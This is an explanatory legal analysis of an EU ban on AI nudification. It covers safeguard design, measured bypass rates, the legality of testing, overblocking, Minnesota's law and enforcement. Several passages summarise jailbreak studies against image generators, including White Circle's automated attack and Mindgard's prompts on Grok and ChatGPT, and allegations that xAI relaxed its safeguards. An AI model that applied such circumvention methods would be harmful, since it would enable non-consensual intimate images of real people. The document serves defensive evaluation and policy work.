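The company then replaces free text for clothing with a menu of garments, since most customers who edit clothing want a jacket or a shirt. The text box remains for backgrounds and lighting, and the software locks the area that shows the person's body. These changes fit recital 12's "safe prompt design and output controls".

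The company also adds three checks:

- An upload filter rejects nude photographs and turns off clothing changes if the person might be under 18.
- A prompt check assesses the text together with the photograph.
- An output filter compares the finished picture with the original and blocks it if it shows more of the person's intimate parts or adds sexual activity.

The output filter follows the exception for harmless edits in Article 5(1b). The upload filter is stricter than the law, which allows a provider to let an adult brighten an existing nude photograph. The company rejects all nude uploads because a simple rule is easier to test, and accepts that this will annoy some customers.

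Finally, it suspends accounts after ten refused requests and adds a form for reporting misuse. People can use the form without an account, because the person shown in a fake nude probably doesn't have one.

No article requires the company to keep a file on these choices, but without records it can hardly show that its measures work "demonstrably", as recital 12 expects. It might keep the following:

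| Question an authority may ask | Evidence the company keeps |
|---|---|
| Does the safeguards test apply? | Dated results from the tests without safeguards |
| Are the measures reasonable for this system? | The options it considered, their costs and its reasons for rejecting some |
| Do they match the state of the art? | A comparison with published system cards and research, with a date for the next review |
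| Do they work? | Test results for the complete system, repeated after each update |
| Does the company correct misuse? | A log of reports, decisions, repairs and repeat tests |

Legal protection for CSAM testers depends on national law, so the company can avoid producing any images by disconnecting the image generator before it runs forbidden text requests through the prompt check.

Three months later, a woman reports that her former partner used the site to make a nude image of her from her profile picture. She forwards a message in which he explains how he did it. Staff try the method on an AI-generated portrait and also get a nude image. The software that locks the body area has a fault, and the output filter failed to recognise the image as a nude.

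Article 5(1a) now requires the company to correct the misuse. The company switches off the text box the same day, although the law sets no such deadline. It then repairs the lock, improves the output filter and tests many variations of the method before restoring the text box. It also searches its records for others who used the method and suspends the accounts of those who made forbidden pictures. It deletes stored copies of the woman's picture after checking whether the police need them as evidence. Not all of these steps appear in Article 5 or recital 12, but together they are a sensible way to meet the duty.

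The company tells the woman what it has done and explains that it cannot delete copies her former partner has saved or sent. She may have separate rights under data protection law, and she can report any copies to the platforms where they appear.

Her report means the company now knows about the method, and recital 12 requires providers to take "known" misuse into account. The report does not by itself prove that the company broke the ban. But if the company had sent her a standard reply and left the fault in place, it would have failed to correct reported misuse. A good record of blocking other requests would not have excused that failure.

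If the staff cannot reproduce the result, they should check whether an earlier version of the site had the fault and ask the woman for more detail. The picture may also have come from another product. A picture of her in a bikini probably falls outside point (ba), so Article 5 would not require the company to fix its site, but it could still suspend the user under its own rules.

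## How well do safeguards work, and how can a provider prove it?

Large companies' safeguards block most forbidden requests, but a determined user can still get past them. Published failure rates vary widely. For DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023, they range from zero to more than half of attempts, depending on who tested it and how. Recital 12 calls for measures that "demonstrably" work, so a provider has to know what a failure rate measures before citing it as evidence.

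### Where the figures of 3% to 13% come from

On 30 November 2026, the technology news site Tech Times quoted bypass rates from just under 3% to 13% for leading image generators. A bypass rate is the share of attempts that produce forbidden output despite the safeguards. The figures very probably come from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov et al., 2026), a September paper by researchers at the AI security company White Circle.

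The researchers ran an automated attack on commercial image generators and looked mainly for female nudity. They submitted each text prompt three times and counted it as a success if a human reviewer found explicit nudity in at least one of the three images. They first refined the attack on each generator with 2,500 image requests, then ran the refined version on three of the generators with another 1,500.

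| System | Successful prompts while refining the attack | Successful prompts with the refined attack |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.16% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.72% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.52% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not reported |

The upper figure in Tech Times is therefore the result for DALL·E 3. The lower one doesn't quite match the result for GPT-Image-2, which failed on slightly more than 3% of prompts. The paper does report a rate of 2.87%, but for a test system that the researchers built from an open model and OpenAI's moderation filter. The quoted range also leaves out the worst result, which was for the image service Leonardo.ai.

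Even the exact figures are weak evidence about nudification. The attack used only text prompts, not uploaded photographs, so it did not test whether the systems would undress a real person, and point (ba) permits nude images that depict no particular person.

The study also doesn't measure ordinary use, because few people send thousands of automated requests. But a provider cannot dismiss it for that reason, because recital 12 also covers foreseeable circumvention through prompts alone. The researchers kept their prompts secret and coordinated with the affected companies before publication, so the companies may have closed some of the gaps by now.

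The researchers measured the 3.27% rate at GPT-Image-2's default moderation level, the stricter of the two it offers developers. A company that builds a photo editor on the model and chooses the permissive level can't rely on that figure. The sample was also small. The 1,500 requests covered about 500 prompts, at three pictures each, so the rate rests on roughly 16 successes. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

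### Why studies disagree

How well a safeguard appears to work depends heavily on who decides whether a picture breaks the rules. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an earlier attack on DALL·E 3, 17 of 33 prompts succeeded according to NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector. A stricter AI judge, which the researchers had calibrated against human labels, found only three violations in 990 requests.

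The stricter judge also makes mistakes. It counted the refined attack as successful for 24.44% of prompts on DALL·E 3, but human review lowered that figure to 13.33%. The human figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the reviewers were members of the research team and agreed with each other only moderately.

These errors could also affect safeguards, because a provider may use the same detectors in its output filter. Across four commercial systems, NudeNet recognised 5% to 24% of the pictures that reviewers had labelled explicit. InternVL2, a general model that can interpret images, recognised 79% to 95%, but at least 65% of the pictures it flagged were not explicit. Detectors would probably do better in everyday use, since many of these pictures had already passed a company's own filters.

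*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual test content, which is a lower but still substantial error rate. In the same study, the chance of getting an unsafe picture from DALL·E 3 rose from zero with the original prompts to over 50% with rewritten ones. A provider that tests only plain requests may therefore get a perfect score from a system that fails half the time against a skilled user. The study's category of unsafe pictures may be broader than White Circle's "explicit nudity", which could explain part of the gap between 50% and 13%.

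*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven leading models, including two image generators. According to the project's web page, *A Safety Report*, the worst-case "safe rate" under attack was 54.00% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. One of the two attacks was PGJ, which Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried on DALL·E 3, with no human-verified successes. The two studies tested different products and used different judges, so their results don't contradict each other, but they can't be used to rank the three generators.

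Seedream refused more requests than Nano Banana Pro, yet it produced more harmful pictures when its filters failed. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the provider also reports what gets through.

### Grok after the January restrictions

xAI restricted Grok's image functions in January 2026, after the scandal that led to the ban. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. Antipov (2026), in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, a Russian article published a day later, wrote that journalists had found dozens of new violations within a couple of days. Antipov links to the magazine Wired, and both articles probably describe the same investigation, so they shouldn't count as two separate findings.

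The investigation is better evidence of poor moderation than of a faulty generator. Some of the pictures may predate the restrictions, and a "sexualised" picture does not necessarily show intimate parts.

In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard tested the generator directly. They got Grok to make pictures of nude women with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The prompt had already worked on ChatGPT. But point (ba) doesn't cover pictures of nude women in general, so this test alone would not prove a violation either.

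Mindgard's work on ChatGPT came closer to the banned conduct. Mindgard found a way to make nude deepfakes of real people, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which relays a BBC report, adds that the researchers then succeeded with another approach and showed the BBC a new image. If that is right, OpenAI had blocked one method but not a similar one. Under Article 5(1a), an authority could ask whether such a fix corrects reported misuse.

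None of these reports gives a failure rate, but they are enough to justify an investigation.

### What Indicator's test can show

The nudifier sites that Indicator examined on 2 December received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to Mantzarlis.

Six of the ten sites in Indicator's test returned a free nude of an AI-generated person. Indicator used an artificial face to avoid abusing a real person, but this limits what the test can prove. The sites did nothing unlawful by producing these nudes, because the person in them doesn't exist. They might also treat real people differently. For example, a site could compare each upload with a list of people who have objected, or with a live selfie of the user. An artificial face would match nobody on the list, so the test can't show whether the list works.

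The test still suggests that these six sites require no proof of consent. But an outside tester usually can't tell what else a site checks, because the checks run on the site's own servers. Indicator found that at least two sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That identifies a likely supplier, but not what the sites check before or after the model runs.

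### What happens after 20 attempts

A 3% failure rate describes a single attempt, and the risk grows when a user keeps trying. If each attempt produces a forbidden image with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one such image in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Bypass rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
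| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 13% | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A user who faces a 3% success rate has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. At 13%, the chance rises to about 94%. In the White Circle study, one attempt means one prompt and three pictures, so 20 attempts would take 60 image requests. A person could send that many in an evening, unless the provider suspends the account first.

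The calculation is only a rough guide, because real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next version too. In an extreme case, three users in 100 know a phrase that always works and the other 97 never get through. The average bypass rate is 3%, and the share of users who succeed stays at 3% however often each person tries.

People also learn from refusals, which has the opposite effect. White Circle's results show this clearly, even though its attacker was a computer program. The refined attack more than doubled the success rate on DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2. The average from an old test is also irrelevant for users who copy a working prompt from the internet.

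A provider should report both the share of requests that get past its safeguards and how many users get past them within a realistic number of attempts. It should also test its account limits as part of the system.

### Lawful requests that the system refuses

A bypass rate shows only one kind of error. A generator that refuses everything has a bypass rate of zero, so a provider also needs the false-refusal rate, the share of lawful requests that its safeguards block.

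Even a filter with low error rates can leave a provider with serious problems, both in what it misses and in what it wrongly blocks. Suppose a photo editor receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them forbidden. Its filter stops 97% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. Each day it blocks 970 forbidden requests and 19,980 lawful ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are lawful. The remaining 30 forbidden requests succeed.

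Tightening the filter helps with only one of them. On White Circle's own test system, two earlier attacks produced violations in 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures under a permissive filter, and in none under a much stricter one. A provider that wants the same result would have to find out how many lawful pictures the stricter filter also blocks.

Complaints suggest that filters do block lawful requests. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie trade says that the generator began to reject ordinary product pictures it used to make. A second post, *Nano Banana Pro*, says that the filter blocks whole categories of clothing and forces small businesses back to expensive photo shoots. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, and both posters have an interest in looser filters. Still, the complaints identify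 the kind of lawful request that a provider should include in its tests.

### Evidence that would persuade an authority

Without an official benchmark, a provider has to design its own test and explain it. The studies above suggest what an authority would want to see:

- results for plain requests, for known methods of circumvention and for lawful requests, reported separately;
- tests of the complete product, with uploaded photographs if users can upload them;
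- human review of a sample, including pictures that the automated judge passed as harmless;
- the number of tests, the number of attempts per request and the definition of a failure.

When a safeguard passes every test, the number of tests determines how low a failure rate the provider can claim. If a provider runs 100 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble what users send, which a provider can check against its records of refused requests.

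It also helps to keep some test requests away from the engineers who tune the filter. If they see every request in advance, they can block exactly those and leave close variants open.

A provider should test its safeguards again before each release, because earlier results may not hold for a changed product. OpenAI acknowledges that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual deepfakes than Images 2.0. A good score for the older version would be weak evidence about the newer one. A provider also can't assume that each version will be safer than the last. The Swiss news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) says that newer models are reportedly even more vulnerable to requests for forbidden nudes. That may refer to other tests, because OpenAI's newer model did better than DALL·E 3 in White Circle's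 published nudity results.

### When the test itself may be illegal

Providers learn the most from a safeguard test when the safeguard fails, but each failure may create material that the law forbids. This is the main obstacle to proving that safeguards work, and the legal position depends on whether the material depicts a child or an adult.

For child sexual abuse material, recital 13 makes an allowance for legitimate tests of whether a system complies with the ban. A researcher comparing filters in general, without testing compliance, fits this description less well.

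Because the allowance depends on a defence in national law, a company with testers in two member states may need legal advice in both. The provider's permission would not solve this, because a company cannot authorise what criminal law prohibits.

Recital 13 does not cover testing with intimate images of adults. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a system's release, but data protection and criminal law still apply. Testing after release is legally riskier. A professional tester who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for a nude is using the system to generate forbidden material, even if the aim is to expose a weakness. The tester could argue that the true purpose was evaluation, but Article 5(1a) has no express exception for that.

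Consent avoids most of the difficulty, because point (ba) does not cover intimate images made with valid consent. Mantzarlis proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect testers who meet set conditions, and the use of real photographs donated for testing. Mantzarlis sees the alternative as giving regulators full insight into how nudifiers process the images they receive.

Using donated photographs would fix the main weakness in Indicator's test. A volunteer would give explicit consent to a nude version of her portrait, so the test would not abuse anyone. The tester would keep her consent form and upload only the portrait. If the site required only a ticked box before returning a nude, it would have failed to check the consent of a real, identifiable person.

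Some testing of this kind may already be lawful, but a safe harbour would make it much less risky. It could specify whether a tester may ignore a site's terms of use, who may see the results and when the tester must delete them. It would also need rules to protect the donors. An employer that asks its staff for portraits can hardly be sure that they agreed freely, and a donor who changes her mind cannot withdraw a picture that a nudifier site has already copied. The tester would also need new donors from time to time, because a site could be set up to recognise reused portraits and refuse only those.

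Donation can't work for CSAM, because no consent can make it lawful. A provider without a clear defence in national law can still test the parts of its system separately. It can run its prompt filter with the generator disconnected, check whether its age classifier recognises children in ordinary clothed photographs, and check whether its output filter blocks adult nudity. Good results would make it less likely that the whole system fails, but they would not measure how often it does.

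## Does the standard push providers to block lawful images or check identities?

A provider can lower its bypass rate by refusing more lawful requests. Critics of the ban, including Reclaim The Net, argue that a vague test backed by a large fine will lead many providers to refuse requests for art, satire, health content and swimwear. They also fear that the consent requirement will lead to identity checks and records of who appears in intimate pictures.

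### Why a provider might refuse too much

Suppose a provider loses €1 in business each time it wrongly refuses a request, and €1,000 in expected liability each time it produces a forbidden image. It then saves money by refusing every request of a given type if more than about one in 1,000 is for a forbidden image, even though the other 999 are lawful.

Article 5(1a) weakens this incentive because compliance depends on whether the system reliably prevents forbidden images, and providers aren't fined for each one that gets through. A provider whose safeguards are clearly good enough gains little from refusing more. But the standard is vague and sets no threshold, so providers can't tell when they have reached that point and are more likely to overblock to be safe.

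The safeguards test doesn't penalise a provider for blocking too much. The word "reasonable" may protect a provider from an authority that demands an absurdly strict filter, but the provider can still choose to use one. The main restraint is the risk of losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

There is little evidence of overblocking. White Circle's detector tests and complaints on Google's developer forum suggest that safeguards can block lawful images, but they don't show that the EU ban has made any provider stricter. A better test would be to send the same lawful requests from inside and outside the EU, before and after 2 December.

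### Is the interference proportionate?

In recital 14, the European Union accepts that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but calls the interference justified and proportionate. It cites competing rights from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child. The Charter allows limits on rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the restricted right and go no further than necessary.

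The recital's defence is convincing as far as the ban's own scope goes. Swimwear pictures and nudes of invented people are usually lawful, and an adult can consent to a realistic nude of themselves.

However, recital 14 deals with what the law forbids and doesn't mention lawful images that a cautious filter also blocks. For example, a cancer charity might want a realistic picture of an invented woman examining her breasts. Point (ba) does not cover the picture, but a nudity filter may well reject it.

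Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms responsible for keeping out infringing uploads, but forbids them to block lawful ones as a result. The Court of Justice relied partly on that protection when it upheld the article in 2022 (case C-401/19). The nudification ban has no such clause. The comparison is imperfect because blocking an upload suppresses something a person has already made, while a safeguard on a generator prevents a new image from being made. Still, a court could use the same reasoning to stop an authority from demanding a filter that rejects whole categories of lawful pictures.

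Satire is different because the ban itself forbids some of it. A satirist may use an image generator to draw a cartoon of a prime minister as the emperor with no clothes, but a photorealistic version that shows the politician's genitals is unlawful unless the politician consents. Under recital 12, the absurd setting makes no difference. The critics have a fair point here, since European courts usually give political satire strong protection. But an exception would be easy to abuse, because people who make fake nudes of female politicians could call them jokes.

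### Can a provider avoid asking who is in the picture?

The provider of a general-purpose image generator can avoid consent checks by blocking all realistic intimate images. A filter can detect a naked body without identifying the person, so the provider needs no names, identity documents or database of faces. Recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent only where a system is intended for intimate material.

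This solution makes overblocking worse, because the generator also refuses adults who want a nude picture of themselves. A provider that collects less information about the people in its pictures has to refuse more lawful requests. It can reduce overblocking by allowing nudes of invented adults while refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph or anyone the user names.

The privacy objection would be far stronger if lawmakers had adopted the broader consent rule that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann proposed for edits to images of real people. Under that rule, someone who brightened a wedding photo might have needed proof of consent from every guest.

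Account bans could also create pressure for identity checks, because a provider may start asking for a phone number or an identity card to keep suspended users from returning. Article 5 does not require such checks, and they would burden many innocent users. Limiting photo editing for new accounts would be less intrusive.

### What data protection law would demand

A service that makes intimate images of real people can hardly avoid some kind of check, and the AI Act does not exempt the service from the GDPR. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows the processing of sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias.

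A hypothetical service makes nude portraits of consenting adults. When a man uploads a photograph of his partner, the service sends her a link, describes the picture it will make and asks for her explicit agreement. Because he could have had the link sent to someone else, the service compares the photograph with a live selfie. It also checks that she is an adult.

The service has to confirm that the woman who agreed is the woman in the photograph, and it can do that by comparing faces, without her name or passport. Proof of age may require a document, but a separate company could check it and tell the service only that she is over 18.

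Even so, the service handles very sensitive data. The GDPR restricts the processing of data about a person's sex life, and of biometric data used to identify someone. Explicit consent is the obvious legal basis for both, but the service may lack it when the faces don't match. If the man has uploaded a picture of a colleague and a friend has supplied the selfie, the service has analysed the colleague's face without her consent to protect her. No exception in the GDPR clearly fits this case. A human reviewer could compare the pictures without face-recognition software, but then a stranger would see them.

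The service must also be able to prove consent while keeping no more data than it needs. A sensible compromise would be to keep a dated record of what the woman depicted agreed to and whether her face matched, and to delete the selfie and any identity document. Under the GDPR, she may withdraw consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the service would have to stop making images of her and would normally have to delete those it still holds.

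Such a service would probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written risk study that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. The main risk is that even a short consent record can connect an email address to the existence of a nude image, which a hacker could use for blackmail. The critics are right about this danger, but it only affects services that choose to sell intimate images of real people.

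### Minnesota's stricter law

Minnesota's nudification law has no safeguards test. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture or doing it for them. To nudify means to show an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it is that individual's. The law also bans advertising such a service. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

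Minnesota's law uses the state criminal code's definition of "intimate part", which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. If a user edits a picture of a woman in jeans to put her in a bikini, the new picture shows her inner thighs and may break the law. The same picture usually falls outside point (ba), so Minnesota's law may cover many of the Grok images that the EU ban leaves out.

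| Question | EU ban | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|
| Does the depicted person's consent make the image lawful? | Yes, if it is explicit and specific | The law has no exception for consent |
| Can safeguards protect a general-purpose generator? | Yes, if they are reasonable and adequate | The law has no such defence |
| When does the user's technical effort matter? | When the output requires significant technical modification | When the service requires the user's own "technical skill" |
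| Does the ban cover fake intimate audio? | Yes | No |
| Can an absurd setting make a realistic nude lawful? | No | Probably, if nobody would believe the picture |

Minnesota's law also gives providers a stronger reason to block lawful images. If every violation brought the maximum penalty and each wrong refusal still cost one dollar, a provider would save money by refusing all requests of any type in which more than two in a million were forbidden.

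### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, and called the law overbroad. It objected that the law offers no safe harbour to companies that make good-faith efforts to prevent nudified images, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. It also complained that the law covers images the depicted person agreed to or even made, and body parts that people routinely show in public.

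The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), replied that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It argued that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not xAI, and that US law does not protect some of the images at issue, such as sexual images of children. It also argued that the realism requirement exempts parody, because nobody mistakes parody for fact.

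The court has not ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to ask for one. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that he relied mainly on the delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

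xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). American courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. It doesn't show which of the company's arguments the judges accepted, if any.

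Most of these objections would fail against the EU ban. Point (ba) allows images made with valid consent, including pictures people make of themselves. Under Recital 12, the ban does not cover partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. The safeguards test also gives providers much of the safe harbour that xAI says Minnesota's law lacks, although good faith does not protect them if the safeguards don't work.

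The overbreadth objection would also apply to the EU ban, but with less force. EU courts would ask whether the ban is proportionate, and xAI could point to the lawful images its filters have to block and the lack of an exception for satire. It could also object that "reasonable and adequate" is vague, but those words make the EU ban more lenient than Minnesota's. A law that treats every nudified image as a violation is clearer, but providers of general-purpose generators would find it much harder to comply with.

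### The victims' case for a strict standard

Victims' advocates consider failing to block a fake nude far worse than wrongly refusing a lawful image, because a retailer whose swimwear picture is refused can hire a photographer, while a girl can't get back a fake nude that her classmates have shared. In the Minnesota case, Judge Frank called the harm from nudification technology "undisputed" and found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

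Potential victims can do very little to protect themselves. Jane Doe 4, a plaintiff in a class action against xAI, said in a statement published by her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser that an abuser can use any photograph of a child, even one that was never online. Strict safeguards in the generator protect people who cannot opt out of having their photographs used.

Abusers can also choose the product with the weakest safeguards. Jane Doe 4's lawyer told NPR (2026) that police had told her client that her stepfather used Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models. This is a third-hand account from one side of a lawsuit, but it is plausible. If nine generators refuse and the tenth complies, abusers will move to the tenth, so a standard that allows one lax provider protects far fewer people than one would expect from the average refusal rate.

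Advocates also cannot count on companies to err on the side of caution. Lieff Cabraser (2026) alleges that xAI responded to the Grok scandal by limiting image generation to paying subscribers instead of disabling it, and that it advertised "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. The firm also alleges that xAI instructed the model to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". Tech Policy Press describes another victim's complaint, which alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards that would have prevented the images. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections". If the allegations are true, commercial pressure pushed xAI towards blocking too little.

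Victims' free expression is also at stake. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann warn that sexualised deepfakes have a "silencing effect" on women and limit their participation in democracy. A councillor who stops posting photographs or gives up her seat because of deepfakes loses some of her freedom to speak, and refusal rates don't measure that loss. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted safeguards to be as strict as possible while protecting lawful uses.

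The vague wording worries advocates as well as providers, because a rich company can spend years arguing that its protections were "reasonable", while a victim needs help within hours. Some European campaigners acted before the ban. The Dutch foundation Offlimits (2026) took xAI to court in Amsterdam in February, using a fast-track procedure.

The case for strict safeguards is strongest for child sexual abuse material, because none of it is lawful. But a crude filter may also block ordinary family photos from the beach. For images of adults, overblocking can also harm women, for example by preventing a charity from illustrating a leaflet on breast cancer.

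An authority could reduce this conflict by being strictest about uploaded photographs and named people. Almost no request to undress a real person should succeed, however it is worded. The authority could be more lenient about pictures of invented adults. A provider could then meet a very demanding standard by blocking changes to the body in uploaded photographs, and the charity could still get its picture.

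## Who decides whether safeguards are adequate, and what are the penalties?

The European Commission's AI Office decides whether safeguards are adequate when a company builds an image generator on its own general-purpose model. National market surveillance authorities decide in most other cases, and courts can overrule both. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the maximum is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

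### Which authority handles which generator?

The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that these are systems built on a general-purpose AI model, where the same company or group developed both the model and the system, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

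| System | Who enforces the ban? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's image tool, on OpenAI's own model | AI Office |
| Grok on X, on xAI's own model | AI Office, on both grounds |
| A small company's photo editor, on another developer's open-weight model | National authority |
| An independent nudifier site that uses Alibaba's Qwen | National authority |
| An advertising agency that uses Grok to make forbidden images | National authority, because the agency is an independent deployer |

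National authorities are the primary enforcers of the ban for most dedicated nudifier sites, but not for the best-known generators, so Kitson's description of them as the "primary enforcers" is only partly right. A national authority would probably also handle a company that trains its own model solely to undress people, because such a model is hardly general-purpose.

The AI Office is legally the Commission, so the institution writing the guidelines on the ban will also investigate and fine the largest providers.

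### How a case starts

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion runs an image generator built on its own model. A women's rights group finds that a certain phrase makes the generator undress people in uploaded photographs.

The group can complain to the AI Office through an online tool that the European Commission has set up. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, whether or not they appear in a picture. EU whistleblower rules protect an employee who reports, for example, that the company has switched off its output filter to save money. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative, for instance after a press report.

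People who complain have little control over what happens next. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account, but sets no deadline for a reply. If the group complains to its national authority by mistake, that authority can ask the AI Office to take the case. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the phrase could keep working during that time.

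### What investigators can see

The AI Office can ask for documents by simple request or by binding decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Misleading information can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In this case, investigators would want the company's test results, its log of misuse reports and any record of the phrase. They can also inspect its offices, order it to explain the system and preserve data, and bring in outside experts.

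Market surveillance authorities may not be able to demand an image generator's source code. The European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says they can access source code, but the paragraphs of Article 74 on training data and source code cover only high-risk systems, and ordinary image generators are not high-risk. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets authorities demand technical documents and access to "embedded software" where they need it to assess a product. A court would have to decide whether "embedded software" includes the code of a generator that runs on a company's own servers.

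Source code may not be essential, because it can show that a filter exists but not how often the filter fails. Regulation 2019/1020 also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. An investigator could therefore test the generator through an ordinary user account.

### From a finding to a withdrawal

If the AI Office thinks the company has broken the ban, it must first send its preliminary findings to the company, which can then see much of the file and respond. The company may also offer commitments, such as disabling photo uploads until a new output filter passes an agreed test. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case.

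Such a settlement could protect people sooner than a long dispute, but it would leave the legal meaning of "adequate" undecided. Other providers would still learn something from the settlement, because the AI Office must publish the main content of its decisions on commitments.

Without a settlement, the AI Office can find a breach, order the company to fix it within a reasonable period and impose a fine. If the company does not obey, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

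National authorities follow a different procedure. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 million offers a photo editor that runs on another developer's model and undresses people on request. If the national authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Retraining a model may take longer, so the company would probably have to switch off the undressing function while it works on a fix.

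If the company does nothing, the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the editor on its national market. Regulation 2019/1020 also allows authorities to restrict access to a website when nothing else would stop a serious risk. That power could matter more than fines against nudifier sites with anonymous owners, who are unlikely to pay.

### Who must prove that safeguards are inadequate?

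The wording of Article 5 suggests that the authority must prove that the safeguards are inadequate, and the new rules for the AI Office support this reading. Article 75d protects the Office's right to use "information necessary to prove an infringement", which implies that the Office must prove the infringement. In EU competition cases, which have a similar procedure, the Commission must prove the breach and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

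A provider still has to respond to evidence against it. Suppose investigators make 300 plain requests and get 45 forbidden images. The provider may reply that they tested an old version, or that its account limits would have stopped a real user, but it would need records to support either claim. The AI Office can order it to hand those records over.

The burden of proof applies to disputes about facts, not to disputes about what the law means. Both sides may agree that the generator fails in 2% of attempts but disagree about whether it "reliably" prevents forbidden images. A court would have to decide that as a question of law, and the company would not win just because the answer was uncertain.

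### How large can the fine be?

For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is whichever is lower. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
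|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Small firm | €10 million | €700,000 | €700,000 |

Small mid-caps, which are slightly too big to be SMEs, face the highest ceiling relative to their size. Jarovsky points out that they get the lower ceiling for breaches of the marking rule but not for breaches of this ban. The mid-cap in the table could in theory be fined 35% of a year's turnover. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of at most €3.5 million, but if it grows just beyond the SME limits, its ceiling rises tenfold to €35 million.

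Read literally, the SME rule also sets a maximum fine of zero for a nudifier start-up that had no turnover in the preceding year, because 7% of its turnover is zero. An authority would surely resist that reading, and even if the fine were zero, it could order the start-up to withdraw its product.

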